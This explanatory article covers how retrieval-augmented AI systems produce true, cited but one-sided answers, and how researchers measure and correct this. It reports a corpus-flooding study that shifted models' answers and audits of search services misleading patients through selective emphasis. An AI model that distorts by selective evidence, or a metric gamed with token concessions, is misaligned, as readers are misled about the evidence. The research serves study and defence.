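# Retrieving balanced evidence to prevent one-sided answers from AI systems

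## How an answer can be true, cited and still one-sided

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers from documents fetched for the question instead of relying on its training alone. Search engines use it for the AI summaries above their results, and companies use it for chatbots that answer from company files. Developers adopted it because it gives a model newer information, reduces invented facts and lets readers trace a claim to its source.

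The model writes its answer from a handful of passages that software has selected from a much larger collection. If the selection favours one side of a disputed question, the reader can come away with a wrong idea of the evidence even if every sentence is accurate and properly cited, and the citations do little to expose the problem.

### From question to cited answer

Preparation starts before anyone asks a question. A program cuts the documents into passages, usually of a few hundred tokens at most (a token is a word or part of one). An embedding model then turns each passage into a long list of numbers, called its embedding, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a user's question arrives (the query), the same model converts it too. The retriever, the component that scores documents against a query and returns the best matches, then compares the query's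 numbers with those of the passages. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors q and p:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

A result closer to 1 means a closer match. Many systems also run a keyword search, because embeddings can miss an exact string such as an error code.

The best matches form the candidate pool. Often a second model, called a reranker, reorders this pool. It processes the query and a passage together, which gives a finer estimate of relevance than comparing separate embeddings of the two. Because it has to run once for every passage, engineers apply it only to the pool. The system then keeps only the top few passages, called the evidence set, and the language model writes its answer from them.

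Retrieval systems often discard most of the passages they find before the model answers. In tests for *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, engineers reranked 150 passages and kept 20. They found that 20 worked better than five or ten, but warned that more text can also distract a model. For a collection under about 500 pages, they suggest skipping retrieval and giving the model everything, which isn't possible when searching the web. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, which documents a tool that the company scheduled for shutdown in August 2026, also gives 20 passages as the default maximum for most models. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) reranked 30 passages and kept ten. They gave the model typical instructions to answer only from the retrieved documents,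 cite each claim, and say when the documents are insufficient.

### An invented example: banning cars from a city centre

Suppose a resident asks whether the city should ban cars from its centre, and the retriever returns a candidate pool of 20 passages.

| Stance towards the ban | Passages in the pool | Passages in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| For | 12, of which six reprint one press release | 4 |
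| Against | 5 | 0 |
| Neutral | 3 | 1 |

The system keeps the top five passages. From these the model might write: "There is a strong case for a ban. It would cut air pollution and noise, and make the streets safer to walk in. Cities with such bans usually exempt residents and delivery vans." Each claim cites a passage that supports it. But if the five opposing passages cover shops that lose trade, disabled people who depend on a car, and traffic pushed into the next district, the resident will not learn about these problems from this answer.

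Selective grounding means basing an answer on true, cited passages that are a skewed selection of the available evidence. It can happen without anyone intending it. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), which classifies the ways language models deceive, has a broader category called pragmatic distortion for statements that are technically true but mislead through framing or selective emphasis. It lists selective evidence among the forms that don't require the model to have a goal.

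### Five places where the evidence can tilt

The corpus, the whole collection the system searches, may lean one way before any search begins. Copying can cause this. The car-ban pool includes six reprints, so its 12 supporting passages come from at most seven separate sources. Someone can also deliberately flood the corpus with documents for one side. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, added accurate documents arguing a single side to a collection covering 210 controversial questions. When the additions made up on average 18.9% of the documents on a topic, the answers of all four models they tested moved towards the added side. Fact-checking would not have stopped this, because the added documents were accurate.

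The query can also slant the evidence. Someone who types "benefits of banning cars" will mostly get benefits. Many systems also rewrite the user's words or add searches, which can introduce a further slant. Google gives website owners the example of a question about a lawn full of weeds, for which its AI features might also search "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". If the system added only herbicide searches, the evidence would narrow before the retriever scored any pages.

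The retriever can also make an answer one-sided, because similarity scores mostly reflect subject and wording, and the formula above has no term for stance. If campaigners write of "banning cars from the centre" while shopkeepers write of "access restrictions", a query in the campaigners' words will tend to favour the campaigners' pages. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2026) cites two benchmarks. One measured retrievers' lean towards supporting passages at about 58.5%, and the other found that retrieval covered every perspective in only 40% of cases.

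The final selection can remove a position that the retriever found, as in the car-ban example, even when the selection is unbiased. If the system picked five of the 20 passages at random, it would miss all five opposing ones about 19% of the time, compared with less than 2% if it picked ten. A minimum score for admission can have a similar effect, and OpenAI's current developer guide, *Retrieval*, warns that a high threshold may exclude useful passages.

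Last, the model can write a one-sided answer from mixed evidence by quoting only the half of a page that suits the question. It is much less able to fill a gap left by an earlier step. A model may well have learned in training that car bans worry shopkeepers, but an instruction to use only the retrieved documents, meant to prevent invention, also rules out mentioning this if the documents don't.

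### What the usual scores measure

Developers seldom read thousands of answers themselves, so they use automatic scores. Many of these are based on *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), which proposed three measures that don't need a reference answer written by a person.

To measure faithfulness, a language model splits the answer into separate statements and checks which follow from the retrieved text. The score is F = V / S, where S is the number of statements and V is the number supported. The car-ban answer contains five statements (a strong case, less pollution, less noise, safer streets, the usual exemptions), and the retrieved text supports all five, so F = 1.

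For answer relevance, a language model reads the answer and generates questions that the answer could address. The score is the average similarity between those questions and the user's question. Es and colleagues intend this to penalise incomplete answers, and it may do so when an answer strays from the question or stops short. But a model reading a one-sided answer about car bans would still generate questions about car bans, so any penalty is likely to be small. Their third measure, context relevance, is the share of sentences in the retrieved text that help to answer the question. Five passages about car bans can score well on this measure even if they all take the same side.

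Context precision, a later addition, concerns the order of the passages. Ragas' *Context Precision*, the current documentation, defines it as follows, where v is 1 if the passage at rank k is relevant and 0 if it is not:

context precision = sum over k of (precision at k × v) / number of relevant passages in the top K

All five car-ban passages are relevant, so precision is 1 at every rank and the score is 5/5. If the evaluator rejected the neutral passage and it was in fifth place, the score would be 4/4, because the denominator counts only the relevant passages within the top K. The 15 passages that the system dropped therefore don't affect the score. One variant, for use without a reference answer, judges each passage by how useful it was to the answer the model wrote. An opposing passage that the model ignored could then count as irrelevant and lower the score.

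These metrics can still measure faithfulness well. The Ragas method picked the same answer as human annotators in 95% of faithfulness comparisons. But Es and colleagues tested it on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages, and each question had to be fully answerable from the page's introduction, so the problem of a missing side could not arise. Yang and colleagues point out that on disputed questions, an answer may faithfully restate a one-sided context and still score well on such metrics.

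Bal and Puhan found that faithfulness barely changed when retrieval missed more of the evidence an answer needed. They ran 250 biomedical questions through five retrieval strategies and kept everything else the same. Contextual recall, which measures whether the retrieved text contains the information needed for the answer, ranged from 0.775 to 0.887, while faithfulness stayed between 0.893 and 0.902. With no documents, faithfulness rose to 0.978 because the scoring tool had no text for the answer to contradict. The questions were not contested, so the results don't measure whether answers were one-sided.

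Contextual recall is not a reliable remedy, because someone must decide beforehand what information the answer needs. If that person's model answer lists only the advantages of a car ban, the top five will pass again. Few existing benchmarks help. Of 36 that Agrawal and colleagues surveyed, one tests how well a system combines differing opinions and two more partly test perspectives; the rest assume there is a correct answer. As an example, they give a reply about the qualities that start-up chief executives need. It mentions assertiveness, competitive drive and conviction but not empathy or inclusiveness, and they say it would still score excellently on the standard measures. Audits of deployed systems therefore add their own tests. *DeepTRACE* (2025), for example, counts the debate answers that lack either pro or con statements.

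### Accurate medical answers that mislead

Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case that this matters outside the laboratory. In *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, they argue that a medical answer can repeat its sources line by line and still leave a patient with a very different impression from the one the sources give. They sent 178 queries to Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity, had a language model label the answers, and spot-checked the labels.

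Some queries concerned 13 diagnoses that the medical literature largely treats as controversial, including chronic Lyme disease and adrenal fatigue. When the query was only the condition's name, both services mentioned the controversy every time. When it asked for the condition's symptoms, Google mentioned the controversy 56% of the time and Perplexity 69%. A person who asks about symptoms probably believes the condition is real, so the answers omitted the warning more often for the people most likely to need it. Wong and colleagues describe answers that listed symptoms without mentioning the controversy even though their sources discussed it, so retrieval was not always the cause of the omission.

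Other queries came in two versions, one asking why a procedure was safe and the other why it was dangerous. On average, 16% of the pages Google cited for either version were cited for both, compared with 31% for Perplexity. One service cited the same Healthline article on suprapubic catheters, which drain the bladder through the abdomen, in both answers. One answer said they are dangerous because they carry a risk of infection, and the other said they are relatively safe because they lower the risk of urinary infection. Both claims can be true, since the second compares them with ordinary catheters. A patient deciding whether to have one needs to know both.

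When asked about the complications of 28 medical procedures, Google and Perplexity listed them, but only 4% of Google's answers and 5% of Perplexity's included how often they occur. Only 6% and 10%, respectively, mentioned any benefit of the procedure. Wong and colleagues explain the harm through pragmatics, the study of how people infer more than the words state. People expect a helpful speaker to tell them what they need to know, so a patient who gets a bare list of complications may conclude that they are common or that the operation has little benefit.

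Wong and colleagues discuss the objection that people should get what they ask for. On this view, a patient may already know the benefits of an operation and want only the risks, and a system that keeps adding unrequested context is patronising and harder to control. They reply that people tend to search for confirmation of what they already believe, that good health literacy does not fully protect against this, and that clinicians and researchers have specialist tools. The objection is strong for "why is hysterectomy dangerous", which asks for one side, but much weaker for "symptoms of adrenal fatigue", which does not suggest that the user would rather not hear that doctors dispute the diagnosis.

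The percentages call for some caution because the researchers built most of the queries from templates and both services have changed since. The researchers also measured only what the answers contained and had no patients read them, so the claim that the answers mislead is based on the researchers' own reading and on physicians' experience of how patients use such information.

### Relevant, diverse, balanced and representative

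People trying to fix one-sided answers use four terms that are easy to confuse. Evidence is relevant if it bears on the question, as all five of the top car-ban passages do. It is diverse if the passages differ in content, so four different arguments for the ban would be diverse even with none against it. It is balanced if the positions get equal or nearly equal space, however strong the case for each. It is representative if it matches a stated target, such as the range of positions or the strength of the evidence behind them, and people disagree about which target is right.

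## Testing evidence and answers for one-sidedness

People who disagree about what a representative evidence set should contain can still agree that when informed people hold two positions on a question, the set should at least include both. Researchers have built tests for this, some for the retrieved passages and some for the finished answers. Developers need both kinds, because a developer who tests only the answer can't tell whether the retriever missed a position or the model left it out.

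### Checking whether the passages cover every perspective

Chen and Choi (2024), in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, built BERDS, a benchmark of 3,208 questions that divide people, such as whether ChatGPT will do more harm than good. The questions come from a collection of opposing arguments called ArguAna, the debate website Kialo, and opinion surveys of Americans. Each question has an average of 2.28 perspectives. Most have one in favour and one against, though a Kialo question about the best alternative to Twitter has one for each suggested site. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote most of the perspectives. The researchers checked 60 examples by hand and found minor errors in two.

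Many retrieval benchmarks mark the correct documents in advance, so each works with only one collection. Chen and Choi instead used a language model to judge whether each retrieved passage supports each perspective, so the same questions can test a retriever on any collection.

Their main score, MRecall@k, takes the top k passages for a question that has m perspectives:

MRecall@k = 1 if the k passages together support all m perspectives, and 0 otherwise

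If there are more than k perspectives, the k passages must support k different ones. The benchmark result is the percentage of questions that score 1.

In the car-ban example, the two perspectives are that the city should ban cars from its centre and that it should not. Of the top five passages, four are in favour, one is neutral and none are against, so MRecall@5 is 0, with no partial credit for covering one side. If a passage about shops losing trade replaced the neutral one, MRecall@5 would rise to 1. Precision@5, the share of passages that support any listed perspective, would rise from 4/5 to 5/5.

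A score of 1 is a low bar, because a set with four passages on one side and one on the other passes just as a three-to-two split does, and a weak opposing passage counts as much as a strong one. The result also depends on who wrote the list of perspectives. If someone added a third, such as a ban during shopping hours only, the improved set would fail again.

### Missing from the corpus or lost in selection

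Chen and Choi ran five retrievers on up to three corpora: Wikipedia, a web snapshot called Sphere with 906 million passages, and the top 100 Google results for each question. They then pooled the top 100 passages from several retrievers and checked whether the pool contained every perspective.

| Corpus | All perspectives covered, best retriever, five passages | All perspectives covered, pooled top 100s |
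|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 17.9% | 62.7% |
| Google results | 35.4% | 81.0% |
| Sphere | 39.5% | 89.2% |

The best retriever was NV-Embed-v2, which led a standard ranking of embedding models in October 2024. It was good at finding relevant text on Sphere, where its top passage supported one of the perspectives 71% of the time. But even ten passages covered every perspective for only 55.5% of questions. When the retrievers covered only one side of a two-sided question, they more often covered the supporting side.

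The pooled figures suggest that on the web, the missing perspective was usually available but the retriever ranked it too low. On Wikipedia, at least one perspective was absent even from the pool for more than a third of the questions. A company whose chatbot searches a few thousand internal files may have a similar gap, and reordering the results won't help if nobody wrote the missing document.

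Keeping more passages also helps. On Sphere, the top 100 passages from Contriever, an older retriever, covered every perspective for 83% of questions, and for those questions it needed 17.8 passages on average. A system that keeps 20 passages is therefore much more likely to cover every perspective than one that keeps five, although a longer evidence set can distract the model.

The 89% is probably too high, because the judge makes mistakes and a large pool gives it more chances to make them. Chen and Choi compared their judge with human labels on 542 passage-perspective pairs. Their published scores imply that it accepted about 7% of the pairs that people rejected and missed about 40% of those that people accepted. If the false acceptances were independent, a perspective that no passage supported would have about a 30% chance of at least one false match among five passages, and would almost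 certainly have one among 100. Real mistakes tend to cluster on particular questions, so the effect is smaller, but some of the gap between 40% and 89% must come from the judge's mistakes.

Song, Kim and Kim (2026), in *MULTI3IR*, collected about 105,000 questions from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange and used about 1,000 of them to test how many perspectives retrievers cover. These perspectives are more like different parts of an answer than opposing positions. For "Why are so few foods blue?", one concerns the rarity of blue pigments and another how people react to blue food. On average, the top ten results from three recent retrievers covered at most 28.8% of the perspectives, or 39.5% when a language model judged the matches. When Song and colleagues searched with a description of each perspective instead of the original question, coverage by the first, stricter measure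 rose to between 44% and 57%. They conclude that the query is the bottleneck. Part of the improvement comes from the test's design, though, because they had originally collected the documents by searching with those same descriptions.

Song and colleagues also report scores of 54% to 79% on BERDS questions with five passages, but the difference between these scores and 39.5% doesn't show how much retrievers have improved since 2024. They used only the ArguAna questions, searched a different corpus, and averaged the share of perspectives covered. A question with one of its two sides missing scores 50% by that measure and zero by MRecall.

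A general diversity score is a poor substitute for either measure. *Finding the Right Balance* (2026) tested methods for diversifying results on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that need more than one document. The methods raised two scores for how spread out the passages were, but the passages covered less of what the questions needed.

### Measuring how far the evidence leans

Coverage scores don't measure the proportion of evidence on each side. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, measure this balance by scoring each document from −1 to 1 according to which side it supports and how strongly. They then compare the average score of the documents a system read with the average for all the documents available to it.

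If each document scores 1, 0 or −1, the car-ban pool averages (12 − 5) / 20 = 0.35 and the top five average 4 / 5 = 0.8, so the selection leans much further towards the ban than the pool does. The pool's average falls to (7 − 5) / 15, or about 0.13, if the six copies of one press release count as one document. Xiao and colleagues weight all documents equally by default but allow other weights for duplicates or quality. They present the average as a description of the chosen documents and don't claim that it gives the right answer to the question.

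The researchers applied this to deep-research agents, which search repeatedly, using what they have read to choose the next search, and then write a report. An early supporting document can lead an agent to search for similar documents and stop before it finds any counter-evidence. To test for this, the researchers ran Open Deep Research, a publicly available agent, in pairs of runs that received the same documents in different orders, one with the supporting documents first and the other with the opposing documents first. Both runs in a pair began with the same query, but by the fourth search their queries differed in 64% of pairs.

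In 49% of 216 runs across 36 debate tasks, the average stance of the first two documents misclassified the whole pool as for, against or neutral. Two documents are a very small sample, and the researchers had deliberately sorted the results by stance, so ordinary searches may well do better. They also built a statistical correction that estimates the pool's average stance from the few documents the agent opened, and it cut the error rate to 31%. The correction requires a log of the probability that the agent would choose each document. Developers can record that for their own systems, but an outside auditor usually can't.

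### Counting statements for and against

Tests of answers grew out of users' complaints. Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Search Engines in the AI Era*, watched 21 people with technical expertise use YouChat, Bing Copilot or Perplexity. Some of the questions were leading questions based on debate topics, such as "Why should zoos exist?" or "Why should zoos not exist?". Nineteen participants complained that the answers took the side implied by the question. One said an answer seemed to conform to the question even though the sources it cited discussed both positives and negatives, so testing the evidence set alone would not have caught the problem.

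Some of the same researchers then automated the check in *DeepTRACE*, presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They asked nine public search and research services 168 leading questions from the debate website ProCon. A language model split each answer into statements and labelled each statement as agreeing with the side implied by the question, disagreeing with it, or neutral. An answer counts as one-sided unless it has at least one statement on each side. It counts as overconfident if it is one-sided and a model also rates the confidence of its tone 5 out of 5.

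The invented car-ban answer would count as one-sided because four of its five statements favour the ban and the fifth, on the usual exemptions, is neutral. The published results for deep-research and similar modes, and for GPT-5's ordinary web search, date from 27 August 2025.

| System | One-sided | Overconfident | Statements per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 141.6 |
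| YouChat deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 52.7 |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 30.1 |
| GPT-5 web search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 34.9 |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 23.9 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 36.7 |

A longer answer has more chances to include an opposing statement, which may partly explain GPT-5's lead. But its deep-research reports contained about 142 statements each, and more than half of the reports had no statements on one side. Copilot had the most one-sided answers and no overconfident ones, so a cautious tone does not indicate that an answer is balanced.

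With 168 questions, a result near 55% has a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points. The difference between GPT-5 and YouChat could be due to chance, but the gap between either of them and Copilot is far too large for that. The rates apply only to leading questions, and the same system might well give a more balanced answer to a neutral one.

The table dates from August 2025, and OpenAI and Google have released newer models since then. Most later audits measure something different. Xiao and colleagues examined what an agent reads, while *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) examines how AI search turns Reddit discussions into an answer. According to that paper, earlier audits focused on the choice of sources, factual accuracy, citations and users' exposure to information.

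### Answers that get the wrong mark

The one-sided measure is easy to satisfy. If the car-ban answer ended with "Some shopkeepers object", it would pass, though the resident would still not learn what the shops stand to lose. A developer who tuned a system to this score could end up with a token sentence at the bottom of every answer.

Small concessions also make the label uncertain. When *DeepTRACE* asked GPT-5 deep research why bottled water should not be banned, the answer called its environmental impact real but relatively modest. A judge could classify that sentence as supporting a ban, opposing one, or neutral. If the answer makes no other concession, that choice determines the label.

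The one-sidedness measure in *DeepTRACE* can also penalize a good answer. If asked whether smoking causes lung cancer, a system should say that it does and give the evidence. The measure counts that answer as one-sided because it has no statement on the other side, and adding a false denial would improve its score. *DeepTRACE* acknowledges that it doesn't check whether answers are correct. Its measure suits contested questions, and a test should include some settled ones as controls.

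*Super Research* (2026) proposes an Objectivity Score. The evaluator compares an answer's certainty and spread of evidence with a reference map of the dispute, so a firm answer to a settled question should score well. But someone has to build the map, and any slant in it carries over into the scores.

Other researchers compare answers with views people have expressed. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes PluralEval, which collects separate opinions from online discussions, groups similar ones, and has a model check which groups an answer expresses. This catches positions that a simple list of pros and cons would miss, but it also creates an incentive to list every view. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a system can appear more pluralistic just by producing more views, including unsupported ones, and recommends checking that people hold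 the views or consider them defensible.

### Asking the same question from both sides

Mirrored questions show how much the wording alone changes the result. A tester asks why the city should ban cars, then why it should not, and compares the two sets of passages and the two answers. The available evidence is the same for both questions, so apart from normal variation between runs, any difference comes from how the system responds to the wording. Chen and Choi found that retrievers favour whichever side the query states, so retrieval can cause part of the difference.

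The largest published test of this kind, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), covers how models write but not how they retrieve evidence. Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. Each pair made the same kind of request from opposing political positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses, including its own, on three separate measures: whether both requests got equally good help, whether the responses acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused.

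Even-handedness and acknowledgment of opposing views need to be measured separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, but only 35% of its responses acknowledged opposing views. A model can write an excellent essay for each side without mentioning objections in either. This treats the two people who asked fairly, but each of them sees only one essay. For a search system, acknowledging opposing views matters more, because few users will go back and ask the opposite question.

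Llama 4 had the lowest even-handedness score, 66%, and the highest refusal rate, 9%. Anthropic cautions that differences in the models' settings and instructions can affect the comparison, and that scores may vary between runs by more than the stated confidence intervals.

### How far the judges agree

Nearly all these tests rely on a language model to decide which side a passage or sentence supports, and people themselves often disagree about this. In the BERDS study, two human annotators gave the same label to 85% of 176 pairs. But most pairs were clear negatives, so chance alone would have produced agreement on about two-thirds of them. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

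kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chen and Choi report a kappa of 0.56, which is moderate agreement (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance). Their automatic judge matched the human labels almost as well as a second person did, with an F1 score of 62 against 66 (F1 combines false matches and missed ones, and 100 is perfect). Some of the judge's apparent errors are probably cases on which people would also disagree.

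*DeepTRACE* provides less evidence that its labels are accurate. The researchers compared the model's judgements with those of human annotators and found a correlation of 0.72 for the confidence of 100 answers and 0.62 for 100 checks of whether a source supported a statement. They report no such comparison for the pro and con labels, which are used to determine whether an answer is one-sided. In the conference version, they say they interpret the model's judgements descriptively and don't treat them as ground truth.

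High agreement between two model graders can overstate their reliability. In the political test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But the six models averaged about 90% on this measure, and two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them. Models can also miss the same problems. Anthropic found that the correlation between the two graders' overall scores was weakest, at 0.76, for opposing views, the measure closest to one-sidedness. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that the graders weighted parts of the instructions differently, with Claude stricter about comparable substance and presentation.

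The instructions given to a judge model can change what the test measures. The original prompt for OP-Bench, a set of 60 questions with people's own written opinions, had a model estimate whether a person would feel that the whole answer represented their view. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) rewrote the prompt to reward an answer that includes the person's view among several. An answer that sets out four positions fairly might score badly under the first prompt and well under the second.

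A developer should therefore have at least two people label a few hundred passages and statements from the system under test, without seeing the judge's labels, and compare the judge's labels with theirs. The sample needs many opposing passages, because a judge that nearly always answers "no" can look accurate when most passages support no perspective. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends particular care with perspectives unfamiliar to the judge. A judge that doesn't recognise a minority position will mark it as missing even when a passage states it plainly.

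### Testing a system before and after a change

To test whether a new retrieval method makes answers less one-sided, a developer might use 100 contested topics, each worded three ways (neutrally, in favour and against), and a smaller group of settled questions. Someone lists the main perspectives on each contested topic before seeing any results, so that the system's output doesn't define what counts as complete.

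The developer then runs every question with and without the method, keeping the corpus, the model and its instructions the same, and saves the candidate pool, evidence set and answer from each run. Those records show where a perspective disappeared. If it isn't in the pool, a deeper search can show whether the corpus contains it. If it is in the pool but not the evidence set, the final selection removed it. If it reached the evidence set but not the answer, the model left it out.

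Testers should run each question several times, because results vary between runs, especially with agents. Xiao and colleagues repeated their experiments three times and found that the effect of an agent's choice of documents was moderately consistent across runs. The effect of letting the agent decide when to stop was barely consistent, so a single run could easily give a misleading result for that setting.

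The comparison should be paired, which means looking at how the result changed on each topic instead of comparing two overall percentages. Suppose the neutral wording gives 60 one-sided answers out of 100 without the method and 45 with it, because the method fixed 22 answers and spoiled seven that had been fine. The improvement is 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 25. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would widen the interval to about 1 to 29 and make the benefit look much less certain. The seven spoiled answers are also worth reading, since they may show what the method gets wrong.

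A topic with almost no opposing material will probably do badly in all three wordings, so treating the 300 answers as independent observations makes the confidence interval too narrow. One remedy is to resample whole topics with the bootstrap. A program draws 100 topics at random, allowing repeats, includes every wording and run of each, and recalculates the improvement. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. Xiao and colleagues resample whole questions in this way.

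Refusals need their own count. The formula in *DeepTRACE* counts a refusal with no statement on either side as one-sided, which confuses refusing to answer with presenting only one side. Leaving refusals out, however, can lower the rate of one-sided answers without any answer improving. Suppose that 40 of 100 answers are one-sided, and that after a change the model refuses 20 questions, 15 of which used to get one-sided answers. If the other answers stay the same, 25 of the remaining 80 are one-sided, and the rate falls from 40% to 31%.

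## Choosing what the evidence should represent

A test can show that opposing passages are missing, but to fix the fault, a developer also has to decide how many there should be. If the aim is a representative evidence set, the developer must first specify what it should represent.

### What people have meant by "representative"

In 1979 and 1980 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four papers on the phrase "representative sampling", which they thought writers used too loosely. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, list six uses from the first two papers. Writers called a sample representative when:

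- they wanted to praise it and gave no reason;
- nothing in the selection had favoured some members over others;
- it was a miniature of the population, with each group in its true proportion;
- its members were typical or ideal cases;
- it covered the population, with at least one member from every relevant part;
- they had a particular sampling method in mind, which they described later.

Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem (2009), in *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response*, credit the pair with finding nine meanings in all.

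A miniature and a sample chosen for coverage can differ a lot in content. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard measured the effect by training models to predict income using census data from California, where Native Americans made up 0.9% of the people. A miniature of about 31,000 people gave almost exactly the same error as the full training set of about 157,000. A sample of the same size that over-represented people with unusual characteristics raised the error by about 5%, but cut the measured disparity between predictions for White and Native American people by about a third. The same trade-off is much harsher in an evidence set of five passages, because each passage for a rare position takes a place from a common one.

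Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace how all three fields have used the word "representativeness". They argue that it sounds both scientific and democratic, which gives it an authority that the data may not deserve, and they conclude that it "can rarely stand alone". *Representativeness of surveys and its analysis* (2021), a guide for survey researchers, goes further and advises them to avoid the word. A company that calls its chatbot's evidence representative is only praising it unless the company also says what the evidence is meant to represent.

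### Five places, several targets

Suppose the 20 passages in the car-ban pool are all the corpus contains on the subject. Twelve support the ban, five oppose it and three are neutral. Consider also two invented polls. In one, 35% of the city's residents support the ban, 55% oppose it and 10% are undecided. In the other, 80% of transport researchers support it, 15% oppose it and 5% are undecided.

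Multiplying each share by five converts it into places. Each position gets the whole number, and any remaining places go to the positions with the largest fractions. The residents' shares come to 1.75, 2.75 and 0.5, so supporters get two places, opponents three and the undecided none.

| Target | For | Against | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal places for each side, plus one neutral | 2 | 2 | 1 |
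| Shares in the corpus | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Shares in the corpus, counting the six reprints once | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Shares of residents (invented survey) | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Shares of transport researchers (invented poll) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| At least one good passage for each side | 1 or more | 1 or more | Any |

Someone could call any of these sets representative, but the number of opposing passages ranges from one to three in the rows with fixed numbers. Counting the press release once instead of six times moves one of the five places from supporters to opponents. A complete search would keep all 15 separate passages, which is too many for the five places.

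### The case for each target

The simplest option is to give each side the same number of places. Yang and colleagues do this with two supporting passages, two opposing and one neutral, as shown in the table's first row. Nobody has to estimate how common or how well supported each position is, and a campaign can't win extra places by publishing more documents. The main fault is that equal space suggests equal support, which misleads readers on settled questions.

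A developer can estimate each view's share of the corpus directly from the documents. Retrieving evidence in those proportions suits a user who asks for a summary of a hotel's reviews, because the question is about the reviews themselves. For most other questions, this approach is flawed because it gives more places in the results to people who publish more, whether or not they have more evidence or more supporters.

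When a user asks what residents think, it is natural to represent opinions in proportion to how many residents hold them. A good survey can measure those proportions because it includes people who never publish anything. But opinion is poor evidence about facts. A survey finding that 55% of residents oppose a ban doesn't show whether the ban would clean the air. Surveys also cover only a small fraction of the questions people ask, and they go out of date.

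Shares of expert judgement are useful because experts have usually read far more of the evidence than a system can give a model. But someone must still decide who counts as an expert, and transport researchers have no special authority on how much a shopkeeper's income should matter compared with cleaner air. Chasalow and Levy describe a case in which the purpose of the data changed, and with it the kind of people needed to supply it. From the 1860s the US Department of Agriculture relied on volunteer crop reporters, chosen because they judged local harvests better than other farmers did. By the 1920s their estimates had proved inaccurate, partly because neighbours misled them, and the department began asking farmers about their own farms. It then needed people who resembled other farmers, so the volunteers' unusual skill became a drawback.

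Requiring at least one good passage per position can work in a small set and doesn't require knowing how common each position is. *Learning Marginal Viewpoint Utility for Budgeted Evidence Selection in RAG* (2026) takes this approach, choosing passages that are likely to add positions missing from those already selected. The reader learns that each position exists, but not how many people hold it. The quality of each passage also matters, because a poor one can make a strong position look weak.

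Systematic reviewers, who gather all the studies on a medical question, set the proportion of evidence on each side by applying inclusion rules, not by deciding what split would be fair. They write down the question and the rules before they begin. They then search several databases, record the search terms, screen everything they find against the rules, log their reasons for exclusions, and assess the quality of the remaining studies. Another team can repeat the search and challenge it.

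This is the best of the models for a factual question such as whether car bans reduce pollution. But it is slow, even a complete search misses unpublished studies, and the results still have to be fitted into a short answer. A RAG system that has to reply within seconds can still copy the record-keeping by saving its queries, its candidate pool and its reason for dropping each passage.

### How small sets lose minority positions

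The 19% chance that five passages drawn at random from the car-ban pool include no opposing one comes from multiplying the share of non-opposing passages left at each draw:

15/20 × 14/19 × 13/18 × 12/17 × 11/16 ≈ 0.19

The closest match to the pool is three supporting passages, one opposing and one neutral, and the chance of drawing that combination is about 21%. A fair draw is therefore almost as likely to contain no opposing passages as it is to produce this match.

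Random sampling is more likely to miss rarer positions. If 10% of a large corpus takes a position, five random passages will miss it 59% of the time, and the system would need 29 passages for a 95% chance of including it. Allocating the five places in proportion to each position's share of the corpus removes this randomness, but on a two-sided question, a position with less than a 10% share never gets a place.

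One way to avoid this is to handle coverage and proportion separately. The system can give the model one good passage for each position, along with a sentence stating how common each position is and where that figure comes from. The five passages then don't have to reflect the percentages.

### Matching the spread of opinion

Agrawal and colleagues at Amazon argue in detail for proportional evidence on questions of opinion. In their example about American tax, more documents should bring a system closer to the single answer to "What is the corporate tax rate?" But "What do small business owners think about the current tax policy?" has no single answer, so more documents should give a clearer picture of how owners disagree. The researchers call uncertainty about the rate epistemic because it comes from missing knowledge, and the variety of owners' opinions aleatoric because it is a real feature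 of the world. A system that always tries to reduce uncertainty will treat the disagreement as noise.

They use the Wasserstein distance to measure how well retrieved passages match the corpus. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard explain it by picturing two distributions as piles of earth. The distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, counting both how much earth moves and how far.

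The car-ban pool is 25% against, 15% neutral and 60% for, while the original top five are 0%, 20% and 80%. Matching the pool requires moving 20% of the total one step from "for" to "neutral", then 25% one step from "neutral" to "against", a distance of 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45 steps. For a set with three supporting passages, one opposing and one neutral, the distance is only 0.05. Moving a given share from "for" to "against" adds twice as much distance as moving it to "neutral", so a complete reversal of opinion counts as a bigger error than a mild shift.

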